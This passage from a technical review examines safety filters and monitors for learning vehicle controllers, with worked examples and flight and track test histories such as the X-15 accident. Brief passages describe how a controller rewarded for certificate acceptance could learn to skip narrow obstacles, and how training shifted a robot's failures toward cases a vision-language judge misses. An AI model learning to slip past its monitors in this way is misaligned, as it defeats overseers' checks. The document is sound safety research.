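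Suppose the car from the earlier braking example, which needs 33.3 metres to stop from 20 m/s at 6 m/s², approaches a stationary obstacle under a Simplex design. If the switching rule checks the car every 0.1 seconds, the backup has to take over more than 33.3 metres from the obstacle, because the learned controller could accelerate until the next check. At a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², the car would cover 2 metres, reach 20.3 m/s and then need 34.3 metres to stop. The backup must take over whenever a check finds the obstacle within 36.4 metres. That distance depends on the brakes, the motor and the checking rate, not on the learned parameters, so it stays valid however the controller changes.

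### Control barrier functions

A vehicle can be unsafe before it collides with anything. A car doing 20 m/s five metres behind a stationary queue, for example, is about to hit it. Schoellig and colleagues therefore define safety through forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant if a vehicle that starts inside it never leaves.

A control barrier function b describes such a set as all the states x with b(x) ≥ 0. A command u is acceptable at step k if

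b(f(x_k, u_k)) − b(x_k) ≥ −α(b(x_k))

Here f predicts the next state, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. With α(r) = 0.1r, for example, b can lose at most a tenth of its value in one step. The vehicle can approach the boundary, but more and more slowly, and b never becomes negative. If the learner's command fails the test, the filter applies the nearest command that passes.

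Take a car that must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. With gap d, own speed v and leading speed v_L, the barrier function is b = d − 1.8v. In continuous time the condition becomes b' ≥ −γb. The gap changes at the rate v_L − v, and the speed changes at the rate u, which is the commanded acceleration. The condition then gives

u ≤ [v_L − v + γ(d − 1.8v)]/1.8

The table shows the limit for a car at 25 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, with γ = 0.5 per second.

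| Gap | b | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 15 m | 1.4 m/s² |
| 50 m | 5 m | −1.4 m/s² |
| 45 m | 0 | −2.8 m/s² |

A learned cruise controller can request anything. At 60 metres it may still accelerate gently, and at 50 metres the filter makes it brake.

Finding a suitable b is the difficult part. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe set by working backwards from the forbidden states, but Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A barrier function needs less computation but usually covers only part of that set. A predictive safety filter avoids computing a large set in advance. At each step it looks for a complete backup manoeuvre that starts with the proposed command and ends in a small set already known to be safe. If it finds none, it changes the command as little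 as possible. This requires solving an optimisation problem over many future steps while the vehicle moves.

### What every filter relies on

A filter's guarantee depends on what the brakes and steering can do, not on how well the controller has learned. At b = 0, the car in the example must decelerate at (v − v_L)/1.8. If it can brake at no more than 6 m/s², it can do this only while it closes on the car ahead at 10.8 m/s or less. At 20 m/s behind a car that has slowed to 5 m/s, it would have to brake at 8.3 m/s², which is beyond its limit. The set d ≥ 1.8v is then not forward invariant, even though the inequality is correct. A barrier based on stopping distances would fix this by requiring longer gaps at high closing speeds.

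The filter also needs a correct model of the vehicle, or a bound on the model's error. If a wet road limits the backup in the Simplex example to braking at 3 m/s², the backup still takes over at the same distance, and in the worst case the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (52 km/h).

Finally, the learner must not alter the measurements the filter uses. If the filter gets its distances from a perception network that adapts, a drift in scale like the one in the Online Active Learning example can make the backup take over too late. Chow and colleagues point out that Simplex supplies a backup only for the controller. The conversion of raw sensor data into objects and distances remains in the trusted base, the part of the system that must work for the vehicle to be safe. In a modern car, this conversion usually involves large neural networks.

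### Making the controller supply the evidence

Chow and colleagues argue that giving the monitor its own simple perception does not work. They want a monitor to be verifiable (small enough for engineers to prove it correct), honest (it intervenes only when necessary) and sound (it prevents collisions over a wide range of normal conditions). A monitor that is both honest and sound has to tell a snowflake from a motorcycle, and software that can do this is too complex to verify.

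An alternative, certified control, requires the controller to send a certificate with evidence for its proposed action. The certificate contains the action, selected sensor readings, and the controller's interpretation of those readings, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but cannot forge them. A small fixed checker then tests whether the evidence supports the action.

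To drive straight on, for example, the controller submits LiDAR points from the lane ahead. Each point is evidence that the path between the sensor and the reflecting surface was clear. The checker tests whether the points span the whole lane without a gap wider than a set limit. The controller filters out snow and can use any learned method to do so, because a wrong choice of points leaves a gap. In the prototype, the checker had 82 lines of code and the controller had 2,231.

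Chow and colleagues tested this on a car at one-tenth scale. The checker accepted certificates when confetti, used to simulate snow, fell in front of the car. It rejected them when a misconfigured filter had removed thin plastic cables that represented fallen branches. A second checker, for lane markings, caught several errors in recorded drives with openpilot. It took 0.18 seconds per check, which is too slow for production. It failed when paint had faded or other cars hid the lines.

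The permitted gap between points limits what a certificate can prove. One setting rules out obstacles wider than 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres and wider than 90 centimetres at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles an hour. At 96 metres, a certificate can therefore rule out a car in the lane ahead but not a motorcycle. If further training rewarded the controller for getting certificates accepted, the controller could come to favour points that skip narrow obstacles. The checker would still work as designed, but it would miss more of these obstacles. The scheme is also a poor fit for end-to-end networks, because it assumes that the designers can state why an action is safe.

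### Neural Barriers: learning the error bound in flight

A filter can handle an uncertain model by assuming a large error, but this makes the vehicle timid. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, put learning inside the filter instead. They write the motion as

x' = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x)

where f and g are the known model and d is everything it leaves out, such as wind. A small neural network estimates d from recent data. The filter then applies the barrier condition for the worst d within a distance D of the estimate. In their design, the network updates twice a second and D ten times a second, while the filter corrects commands at 100 hertz.

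Conformal prediction sets D by measuring the network's errors on recent data it has not trained on and picking a value that a chosen share of those errors stay below. Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that the order of the data carries no information, which is false for a flying drone's successive states. Pan and colleagues relax this assumption by weighting recent errors more heavily, but the next error must still resemble the recent ones. In simulation, the bound covered too few errors for about the first ten seconds.

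The resulting guarantee holds only with the stated probability. It also applies to each moment separately, so a 90% bound does not mean that 90% of flights are safe. An error that exceeds the bound does not always cause a collision, since it may push the vehicle away from the obstacle. Even so, 90% is far below the reliability that a car or aircraft needs.

#### A gap in the theorem

Nobody can measure d directly. The simpler version of the method estimates it from changes in the measured state, and the guarantee then depends on the quality of that estimate. For a stricter version, Pan and colleagues prove a bound under the assumption that d, its estimate and the trajectories are Lipschitz continuous, which means that there are limits on how fast they can change. If q bounds the error of the predicted state, the error in d is at most

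(L_t l_t + L_h l_h)/2 + (L_h + 2)q

The L terms limit how fast the true and estimated d change with the state, and the l terms limit how fast the actual and predicted states change with time.

The proof considers prediction errors over one second, but the method calculates q from predictions one sample ahead, which is 0.01 seconds in the simulations. Suppose a constant wind adds 1 m/s² of acceleration and the network predicts none. L_t and L_h are then zero and q is about 0.01, so the formula bounds the error at 0.02 m/s² when it is 1 m/s². This looks repairable. For a prediction interval of h seconds, the same proof gives the bound (L_t l_t + L_h l_h)h/2 + (L_h + 2/h)q, which covers the error in this example.

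#### Tests in simulation and in wind

In the simulations with one obstacle, a robot had to follow a circle of radius 2 metres inside a spherical obstacle of radius 3 metres, so the filter had to override it constantly. With D set to cover 60% of errors, the learning filter kept the robot out of the obstacle in all ten trials with each of three disturbances. The disturbance that varied over time was the hardest. On average, the robot stayed 0.36 metres from the obstacle, compared with 1.59 metres for a robust filter that assumed the worst case and learned no model. The version with the Lipschitz theorem stayed 2.62 metres away, farther than the robust filter, so learning gave no benefit in this case.

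For the flight tests, a 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s from three box fans. The filter was supposed to keep it at least a metre from each obstacle's centre, using the simpler version with a 90% bound. The averages over five trials were:

| Filter | Time closer than 1 m | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound, no learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
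| Learning in flight, first trained on 500 samples | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Learning in flight, first trained on 2,400 samples | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Trained beforehand on 150 s of flight | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Trained beforehand on 300 s of flight | 1.38% | 0.12 m |
| Earlier adaptive barrier, constant correction | 53.01% | 0.06 m |

Although Pan and colleagues describe the learning filters as maintaining safety, the drone broke the limit for at least six times as long with them as with the filter that had no learned model. The deepest breach was typically about 12 centimetres in the run with 500 samples and less than one centimetre with 2,400. Learning let the drone fly closer to the obstacles, but less safely. The learning filters were still a great improvement on the earlier adaptive method.

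### AutoSafe: blending the backup with the learner

Filters can also get in the way of learning. When Simplex switches to the backup, the executed command no longer depends on the learner's proposal, so the learner gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace the switch with a blend. Their method, AutoSafe, executes

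ã = (1 − λ)a_θ + λa_safe

where a_θ is the learner's action, a_safe is the backup's, and the weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the vehicle approaches the boundary of the safe set. If Δ is the remaining safety margin, scaled so that it is 1 well inside the set and 0 at the boundary, then

λ = (e^{p(1−Δ)} − 1)/(e^p − 1)

Halfway to the boundary, at Δ = 0.5, the backup has a weight of 0.38 if p = 1 and 0.08 if p = 5. Blending also multiplies the learner's random exploration by 1 − λ, so the learner explores less where a mistake would be dangerous.

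The network learns p along with its driving policy, within fixed limits. In the cart-pole tests, p rose when the backup's objective conflicted with the task, which reduced the backup's influence. The learner can therefore weaken the gradual part of the blend, but it cannot change the hard trigger that gives the backup full control when the margin reaches zero.

Cao and colleagues tested AutoSafe on four simulated tasks over five random seeds, with a Simplex backup they had designed offline from a model of each system. The table gives the average number of safety violations.

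| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose control | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without a filter | 74.4 | 24.4 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Simplex with a hard switch | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Control barrier function | 43.8 | 13.4 | 877 | 17,502 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the quadrotor, AutoSafe also scored 741 on the task, against 17.5 for Simplex. On glucose control, Simplex did slightly better. Simplex should have had no violations on the quadrotor either if its certificate had been exact and it had switched in time. AutoSafe probably avoided violations there partly because it stayed away from the boundary, where small errors in the model matter most. The barrier filter on the four-legged robot did worse than no filter, so calling something a "safety filter" guarantees little by itself.

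AutoSafe's physical test consisted of three runs on a cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole. A Raspberry Pi computed the commands 50 times a second while a remote workstation periodically sent new parameters. Researchers have also tried filtered reinforcement learning on a real ground vehicle, but AutoSafe's evidence does not extend beyond the cart-pole. Cao and colleagues assume that the controller can observe the full state. They acknowledge that a poor model can weaken the backup and that disturbances or moving obstacles may require the safe set to adapt.

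### A better controller can make a monitor less effective

Even if a monitor never changes, its effectiveness can change when the controller learns. The standard argument for a monitor multiplies two numbers:

crashes per km = crashes per km without the monitor × (1 − coverage)

Coverage is the share of the controller's hazardous situations that the monitor prevents from becoming crashes. Measuring coverage and the rate of hazardous situations separately takes much less testing than measuring the crash rate directly. Chow and colleagues cite an estimate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is below that of human drivers. If coverage depended only on the monitor, a manufacturer could measure it once, however often it retrained the controller.

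Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this assumption in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained an end-to-end network as the controller, using reinforcement learning, and saved it at five checkpoints, C1 to C5. The monitor used no machine learning. It compared successive LiDAR scans to track objects and estimate their relative speed, and it braked when the car came within braking distance of one.

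The researchers created trips from 150 starting points, each with four levels of traffic and four random seeds, for a total of 2,400 scenarios. Each controller first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the recorded commands with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. This let them test the monitor on the same hazards, which might not have arisen if it had braked earlier in the trip.

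| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Default traffic** | | | | | |
| Crashes per km without monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | | | | |
| Crashes per km without monitor | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
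| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |

In default traffic, C5 by itself crashed 42% less often than C2. With the monitor, C2 crashed 0.50 × 0.24 = 0.120 times per kilometre and C5 crashed 0.29 × 0.43 = 0.125 times, so the extra training made the monitored vehicle slightly less safe even though it made the controller itself safer. With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor but 18% more often with it.

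In default traffic, the crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 0.38 to 0.165 per kilometre, while those it could not prevent rose by 0.005. So the training removed hazards that the monitor would have caught anyway. An engineer who combined C5's crash rate with the coverage measured on C2 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four traffic levels. The actual average was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

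The rise in crashes per kilometre in default traffic is too small to rely on because it is less than the sampling error. Each traffic level had 600 scenarios, and so at most 600 crashes per controller, which puts the sampling error of C5's coverage at about 0.02, or 0.006 crashes per kilometre. But C5 did worse than C2 at all four traffic levels, by 4%, 14%, 18% and 14%, and the fall in coverage is far too large to be chance.

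### Why the two factors can't be assessed separately

Coverage is an average over the kinds of hazard a controller creates. Suppose the monitor prevents 90% of collisions with a slow car ahead but only 20% of collisions with a car crossing from the side. If the controller creates 0.40 hazards of the first kind and 0.10 of the second per kilometre, coverage is 76%. If training cuts the slow-car hazards to 0.15 per kilometre, coverage falls to 62%, although the monitor handles each kind of hazard as well as before.

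That change alone still makes the vehicle safer, because crashes with the monitor fall from 0.12 to 0.095 per kilometre. The vehicle becomes less safe only if some hazards that the monitor handles badly become more frequent. If the crossing hazards also rise from 0.10 to 0.14, the total becomes 0.127, close to the figure for C5. Falling coverage is therefore a warning and not itself a loss of safety. Guerin (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposes separate measures for the safety gained from a monitor, the hazard that remains, and the performance lost by using it.

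No one seems to have published a replication of the study with a better-trained driving controller. The closest independent test, *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used a simulated robot arm that places a cube in a tray. A fixed vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Training used only the simulator's correct labels, so it did not reward the robot for fooling the model.

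Success rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. The failures of interest were hovers, in which the arm still held the cube above the tray floor. The judge wrongly accepted 31.1% of hovers without training and 50.0% after it. The low camera did not clearly show the space under a cube held below the tray's rim, and the judge accepted 86% of those hovers without training and 90% after it. Above the rim, it accepted about 5% in both cases. Nearly all of the overall increase therefore came from training leaving a larger share of hovers below the rim.

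Unlike the car, the robot still became safer overall. Hovers that the judge missed fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts because hovers had become rare. Only 175 remained in 10,000 attempts, and part of the shift appeared even when the researchers refitted the controller without selecting successes. But the car and robot results both show that a monitor's measured performance does not carry over to the next version of the controller, even though the tasks and kinds of monitor differed.

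Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect exists, not as evidence of how often it occurs. Their car was immature and crashed about once every three and a half kilometres even at its best. All five checkpoints came from a single training run. The set-up also allowed the monitor to prevent crashes but never cause them. In default traffic with C5, the monitor raised false alarms in 0.6% of simulation steps, an average of one every 17 seconds. A real car that braked at each of these would risk being hit from behind.

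They conclude that a manufacturer must test the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part. This is expensive for fleet releases and impossible for a controller that learns during a drive. A filter whose proof covers every possible command avoids this problem as long as the proof's assumptions hold, but learning can change how often they hold. If a controller learned to drive faster in the rain, the Simplex filter and its proof would stay the same, but the car would rely on them more often on roads where its brakes cannot deliver the 6 m/s² that the proof assumes.

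## Flight and track tests in which a small correction is learned in motion

Proofs and simulations depend on a model of the vehicle, which omits slack linkages, slow actuators and electrical faults unless an engineer thinks to include them. All three appeared in one of the earliest long flight tests of an adaptive controller, on the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA flew from 1959 to 1968 at up to Mach 6.7 and above 350,000 feet.

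### The X-15's self-adjusting gain

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet, and an average free flight lasted 12 minutes. During the flight, the plane left the air its tail surfaces needed for control and then returned to it, so no single gain suited the whole flight. The pilot could select the gains on two of the three aircraft. The third, the X-15-3, had a Honeywell controller called the MH-96 that set them automatically.

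NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains the method. A reference model converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rotation rate. The MH-96 multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates by a gain, and moved the tail accordingly. It raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size. The loop's strength is the gain times the effectiveness of the control surfaces, so this rule compensated for thin air without measuring air density.

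Only three gains could change, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, and each had a fixed minimum and maximum. The pilot could select a fixed gain instead. On the first flight, in December 1961, the yaw axis oscillated about ten times a second during the climb, and the pilot stopped the oscillation by switching yaw to the fixed setting.

The MH-96 flew 65 times. It helped most during re-entry, when its higher gain damped out oscillations before the aircraft reached denser air, whereas the fixed-gain aircraft was usually still oscillating at that point. In denser air, pilots rated the two kinds of controller about equally because both damped the motion so well that they could not tell them apart. The MH-96 also coped with half an inch of experimental coating on the tail surface on only one side of the aircraft. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh caution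 that the adaptive systems NASA evaluated in flight were experimental or prototype equipment, and that nobody seriously tried to optimise them.

The gain rarely matched the value the theory predicted. Slack in the linkages hid small oscillations, so the gain could climb too high. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise could push it too low. The gain also determined when the MH-96 switched on the small rockets that steered the aircraft outside the atmosphere. In early simulator tests, a sharp stick movement could unexpectedly lower the gain enough to turn the rockets off for a moment. Engineers added a filter to prevent this, but on one flight electrical noise cut the gains so much that the pilot gave up on the automatic system and fired the rockets by hand.

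A gain that was too high could be worse, and on two flights it made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll. A large command had saturated the electronics, which masked the oscillation that the gain changer was supposed to detect, and the gain rose past the stable limit. The oscillation then grew until the tail surfaces were moving as fast as they could. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch left no movement available for roll.

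The surfaces could turn at no more than 26 degrees a second. If a controller commands such a surface to swing 15 degrees each way once a second, it swings only 6.5 degrees each way and lags by about 0.18 seconds. In the delayed loop described earlier, a lag of a tenth of a second was enough for a high gain to cause a growing oscillation. Describing function analysis makes this kind of calculation by replacing a nonlinear part with its response to a single sine wave. Jeb Orr of Draper Laboratory, who took part in a later review of the X-15, told NASA (2015) that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found the X-15's oscillation.

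### Flight 3-65

The X-15-3 broke up on its 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), Dennehy, Orr and colleagues call it the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The sequence of events below follows Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

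| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | A motor in a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system for almost three minutes |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 1 min 33 s | He rocks the wings for an experiment, banks too far, and the nose starts to drift to the right |
| 2 min 21 s | He reports that the pitch and roll dampers have dropped out |
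| 2 min 58 s | He takes manual control of the steering rockets but leaves the MH-96 on |
| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft comes out of the spin in an inverted dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 starts to drive the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

The trouble began when a motor arced in the thin air, not with gain adaptation. The motor was an off-the-shelf part that had worked on earlier X-15 flights, but only at lower altitudes. Barshi and colleagues also blame a two-mode attitude indicator, which Adams probably read as if it were in the other mode, and ground controllers who kept telling him that he looked "real good". They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the ground had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear.

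The MH-96 probably contributed before the spin, although the evidence is indirect. Barshi and colleagues found that the steering rockets worked only intermittently during the electrical disturbance, and that this may have distracted Adams from the yaw drift. The rockets depended on the adapted gains, and electrical noise was known to lower those gains, so the adaptation is a plausible cause of the interruptions.

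The adaptive loop's contribution after the spin is much clearer. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, put the end of the spin at 118,000 feet and the break-up at about 65,000, where the air is about twelve times as dense. At a constant speed, the tail surfaces would have become about twelve times as effective, so the gain would have had to fall by the same factor in under half a minute, but the loop saturated instead. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from the oscillating surfaces destroyed the X-15. In 1971 NASA had instead said that the saturated system could no longer damp the motions left from the spin, but that account also places the final failure in the adaptive loop.

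Adams was supposed to turn the MH-96 off when he took manual control, but he was handling several failures at once and forgot. Turning it off would probably have prevented the oscillation, though it is uncertain whether he could then have pulled out of the dive.

Dydek and colleagues asked whether modern adaptive control would have saved the X-15. They had no flight-recorder data, so they built a simulation and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. Under the MH-96 controller, the simulated aircraft drifted, spun and oscillated much as the real one had, but it did not show the excessive wing-rocking or recover from the spin. The simulated aircraft survived the same fault with a controller that had a stability proof, and they concluded that with such a design all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely.

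That conclusion goes too far. Dydek and colleagues simulated a surface that permanently loses most of its effect, whereas the real fault was electrical noise lasting almost three minutes. Their actuator model limits how far the tail can move, but its description mentions no limit on how fast, and the rate limit sustained the real oscillation. The simulation also has no pilot to misread an instrument. NASA's later account, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), is based on reconstructed flight data, which makes it the better guide to the causes. Dydek and colleagues do show that a newer adaptive controller can handle one severe fault that defeats the old one.

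### Neural networks on an F-15

Four decades later, NASA tested whether a controller could learn to fly a damaged aircraft. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes flights from early 2006 on a heavily modified F-15. The aircraft's standard controller used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate which control-surface movements would produce the rotation the pilot wanted. Three small neural networks then added corrections for pitch, roll and yaw.

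The neural networks that flew were small, with 23 adjustable weights in all. Each network multiplied a handful of inputs, such as the pilot's command and the current error, by its weights and added the results. Changing the weights had the same effect as changing the gains of the standard controller. It could also create new links between axes, so that a pitch command, for example, moved a surface to cancel an unwanted roll.

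The weights changed 80 times a second. For a single weight W, the rule was essentially

W' = −G(U_err B + L|U_err|W)

where U_err is the error, B is the input that W multiplies, G sets the speed of learning and L the damping. The damping pulls W towards zero, as leakage does, but in proportion to the size of the error. Once the error is gone, the weight stays where it is instead of fading in calm conditions. The damping also limits W, because the rule always moves W towards either B/L or −B/L. If B never exceeds 1 and L is 0.5, a weight that starts at zero can never pass 2.

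NASA added explicit limits on the networks' weights and a dead zone for small errors. Engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and set the dead zone at 120% of the errors they saw. The networks ran on a research computer with no backup, so the limits and safety monitors ran on a separate flight-critical processor.

#### A frozen tail surface

The first simulated failure froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. The flight software held it at its normal position or offset it by 2 or 4 degrees. With it frozen, pulling the stick produced half the expected pitching moment and made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched.

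Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, first with everything working, then with the failure, and then with the failure while the networks were learning. The networks generally improved the pitch response, but in roll the aircraft became prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the motion and make it worse.

A correction can reduce the error the controller learns from and still cause the pilot and aircraft to oscillate. Suppose a pilot sees an error in bank angle and, 0.3 seconds later, commands a roll rate proportional to it. The oscillation grows if the pilot commands more than about 5.2 degrees a second for each degree of error. If the controller adds another 0.2 seconds of lag, the limit drops to about 3.1, and a pilot who was flying comfortably at 4 starts to oscillate. The networks learned from the difference between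 the aircraft and its reference model, and that error does not include the pilot's reaction time.

The weights stayed within their limits, but the effects of the learning spread beyond the problem it was meant to fix and reached the pilot, who was part of the same closed loop. The project had aimed to improve flying qualities by one full level on the standard scale.

To compare the aircraft's response with predictions, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes fixed the weights at the values they had reached by the end of the formation task. A further limitation is therefore that the analysis describes one frozen controller, although the pilots had flown with weights that could still change.

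#### A loss of stability

For the second failure, NASA made the aircraft less stable. The F-15's canards, small wings ahead of its main wings, moved in response to the angle of the oncoming air. Bosworth explains that changing a multiplier on this response changed the apparent stability of the whole aircraft. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that learning improved the stability margins in these flights. The same small networks could therefore help with one failure and cause trouble with another.

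Software simulated both failures, which is a sensible way to test because turning the failure off gave the pilot a healthy aircraft again. But a wing that has really lost its tip also has new drag, vibration and loads.

### An F/A-18 that flew like a rocket

In 2013 NASA used an F/A-18 to test a simpler adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, its heavy rocket. The rocket's ordinary controller has fixed gains, and the adaptive part adjusts how strongly the controller responds. According to NASA, the adaptive part improves performance when the tracking error is excessive and makes the controller less responsive when it detects unwanted frequencies, such as an oscillation.

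This corrects the main weakness of the MH-96, which kept raising its gain in quiet conditions until it reached the edge of stability. The rocket's controller starts from a tested fixed design and moves away from it only after an error or oscillation appears. It's also much easier to analyse. Suppose the fixed loop is stable with its gain multiplied by anything from 0.4 to 2.5. If the adaptive part can choose only multipliers between 0.5 and 2, the loop is stable at every constant value it can reach. The remaining risk is that the multiplier changes quickly, because a margin for constant gains does not cover a gain that swings up and down.

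For the tests, another control layer made the F/A-18 pitch at the same rate as the rocket would. The aircraft flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories, including extreme cases, to test the adaptive software with real sensors, actuators and air. The rocket's bending and sloshing fuel were included only where engineers had programmed a simulation of them. The software adjusted a single multiplier, but this changed the response of the whole attitude controller underneath.

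### Neural-Fly

Neural-Fly, published in 2022 by a team at the California Institute of Technology, learns much more than the F-15 networks did, but does most of it before take-off. It is designed for flight in wind. A drone's controller has figures for the drone's weight and motor thrust, but not for the force from the air, which depends on the wind and on how the drone is moving.

The method splits that unknown force in two:

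f ≈ φ(x)a

Here φ(x) is a set of features that a neural network computes from the drone's motion, and a is a short list of coefficients. The idea is that air flows around a drone according to the same physics in any wind, so the features can stay fixed while the coefficients change.

The team trained the network on 12 minutes of flight data recorded in different winds. An ordinary network's features might contain information about the wind, which would make them unreliable in a new wind. To discourage this, the team used a second network to predict the wind from the features, and the training penalised features that made the prediction accurate. The team then froze the feature network.

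In flight, the controller subtracts the predicted force from its command and updates only the coefficients. Writing â for the current estimate of a, the rule is

â' = −λâ − Pφᵀ R⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀ s

The first term is leakage. The second corrects â when the prediction φâ differs from y, a measurement of the unexplained force. The third corrects â when the drone is off its path, using s, a combination of the errors in position and speed. P sets how quickly the coefficients change and is updated during flight, while R reflects the noise in the measurements.

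Suppose the controller learns a single coefficient, with φ = 1, and the wind pushes with a steady 2 newtons. Leave out the path error for now. If λ is 0.1 per second and P/R is 1.9, the estimate settles at 2 × 1.9/(0.1 + 1.9) = 1.9 newtons, with a time constant of half a second. Leakage makes the correction 5% too small, and the ordinary feedback has to supply the missing 0.1 newtons. Without the force measurement, the controller could learn only after the vehicle had drifted off course.

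The team flew the drone in a wind tunnel with winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, about twice the strongest wind in the training data. The drone's tracking errors were substantially smaller than with the conventional and adaptive controllers tested for comparison. The team also flew it outdoors with onboard sensors. They found that the features transferred to another drone with little loss of performance.

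The frozen features keep this learning unusually local. The planner and the desired path stay the same, and the coefficients can produce only forces that are combinations of the features. But the update rule does not cap the correction, and the features may be wrong for situations the training did not cover, such as a broken propeller. Schoellig and colleagues note that the error bounds of a related method, Bayesian regression on fixed features, become overconfident when the features do not fit. The coefficients then settle on the best available combination and may look well determined, even though no combination is right.

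Turning the learning off is simple in principle, since setting â to zero leaves the conventional controller. But if the drone is leaning into a strong wind at that moment, it loses the full correction at once. A monitor that detects a bad correction would do better to fade it out or hold the last value that passed its checks.

The main addition since then is the 2026 drone test by Pan and colleagues, in which the safety filter also learned a wind force in flight. The drone broke its distance limit for longer with a learned model than without one. Neural-Fly measured success by a smaller tracking error, which would not have revealed this problem.

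### Racing cars: when the correction also sets the speed

On a racing car, the same kind of correction affects much more of the driving. Many racing controllers use model predictive control, in which the controller uses a model of the car to simulate the next stretch of track, chooses the best series of steering and throttle commands, carries out the first command and starts again, many times a second. The model therefore affects the car's route and speed, as well as how the car follows a chosen path.

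In 2019 the AMZ Driverless team at ETH Zurich tested a learning controller on a full-size student racing car. The controller combined a simple model with a correction learned from 300 data points, which it updated during the drive. It used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and stayed further from the edge of the track when uncertainty was high. Lap times fell by 10%.

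A 10% shorter lap time means an average speed 11% higher and, with the same grip, a braking distance about 23% longer. The faster lap was the aim of the test and is a good result on a racetrack, but it also means that learning confined to a correction in the model changed how the whole car drove.

A controller that overestimates grip can take a corner too fast. A car with a grip coefficient of 1.0 can take a corner of 20 metres radius at 14.0 m/s. If the model has learned a coefficient of 1.21, the controller plans for 15.4 m/s. At that speed, the tightest corner the tyres can hold has a radius of 24.2 metres, so the car runs wide. The controller will detect the error and correct the model, but by then the car is already in the corner. A limit on steering angle or acceleration does not prevent this, because each command may be normal.

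The uncertainty estimate helps when the car has driven too little in the current conditions, but it helps less when conditions change and the stored data still look relevant, such as when a corner the car has already driven becomes wet. Competition rules for driverless student cars require a remote emergency stop, which can limit how far a car travels off the track but can't restore grip in the middle of a corner.

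#### Choosing among frozen models

Spotorno, Wagner and Fröhlich (2026), in *White-Box Neural Ensemble for Vehicular Plasticity*, tried to make such learning easier to check. They trained eight neural networks, each on one combination of grip, weight and drag, then froze them. While the car drives, a separate program mixes their predictions. The mixing weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the predicted acceleration stays within the range of the eight networks' predictions.

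Restricting the program to a set of frozen networks bounds the model but not the car's behavior. If the slipperiest network represents a grip of 0.5 and the road has 0.3, the closest value the program can choose is 0.5. The controller may then plan to take a corner about 29% too fast. Engineers can check each frozen network in advance, but they also have to decide what conditions the set must cover.

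The tests were simulations of a 1:43-scale racing car. When the grip suddenly halved, adaptation reduced the position error of the best-trained version from 0.093 to 0.076 metres. When the weight and drag rose as well, it reduced the error from 0.49 to 0.40 metres. That remaining error is about four car lengths at this scale, although Spotorno and colleagues describe the tracking under such combined changes as near-ideal.

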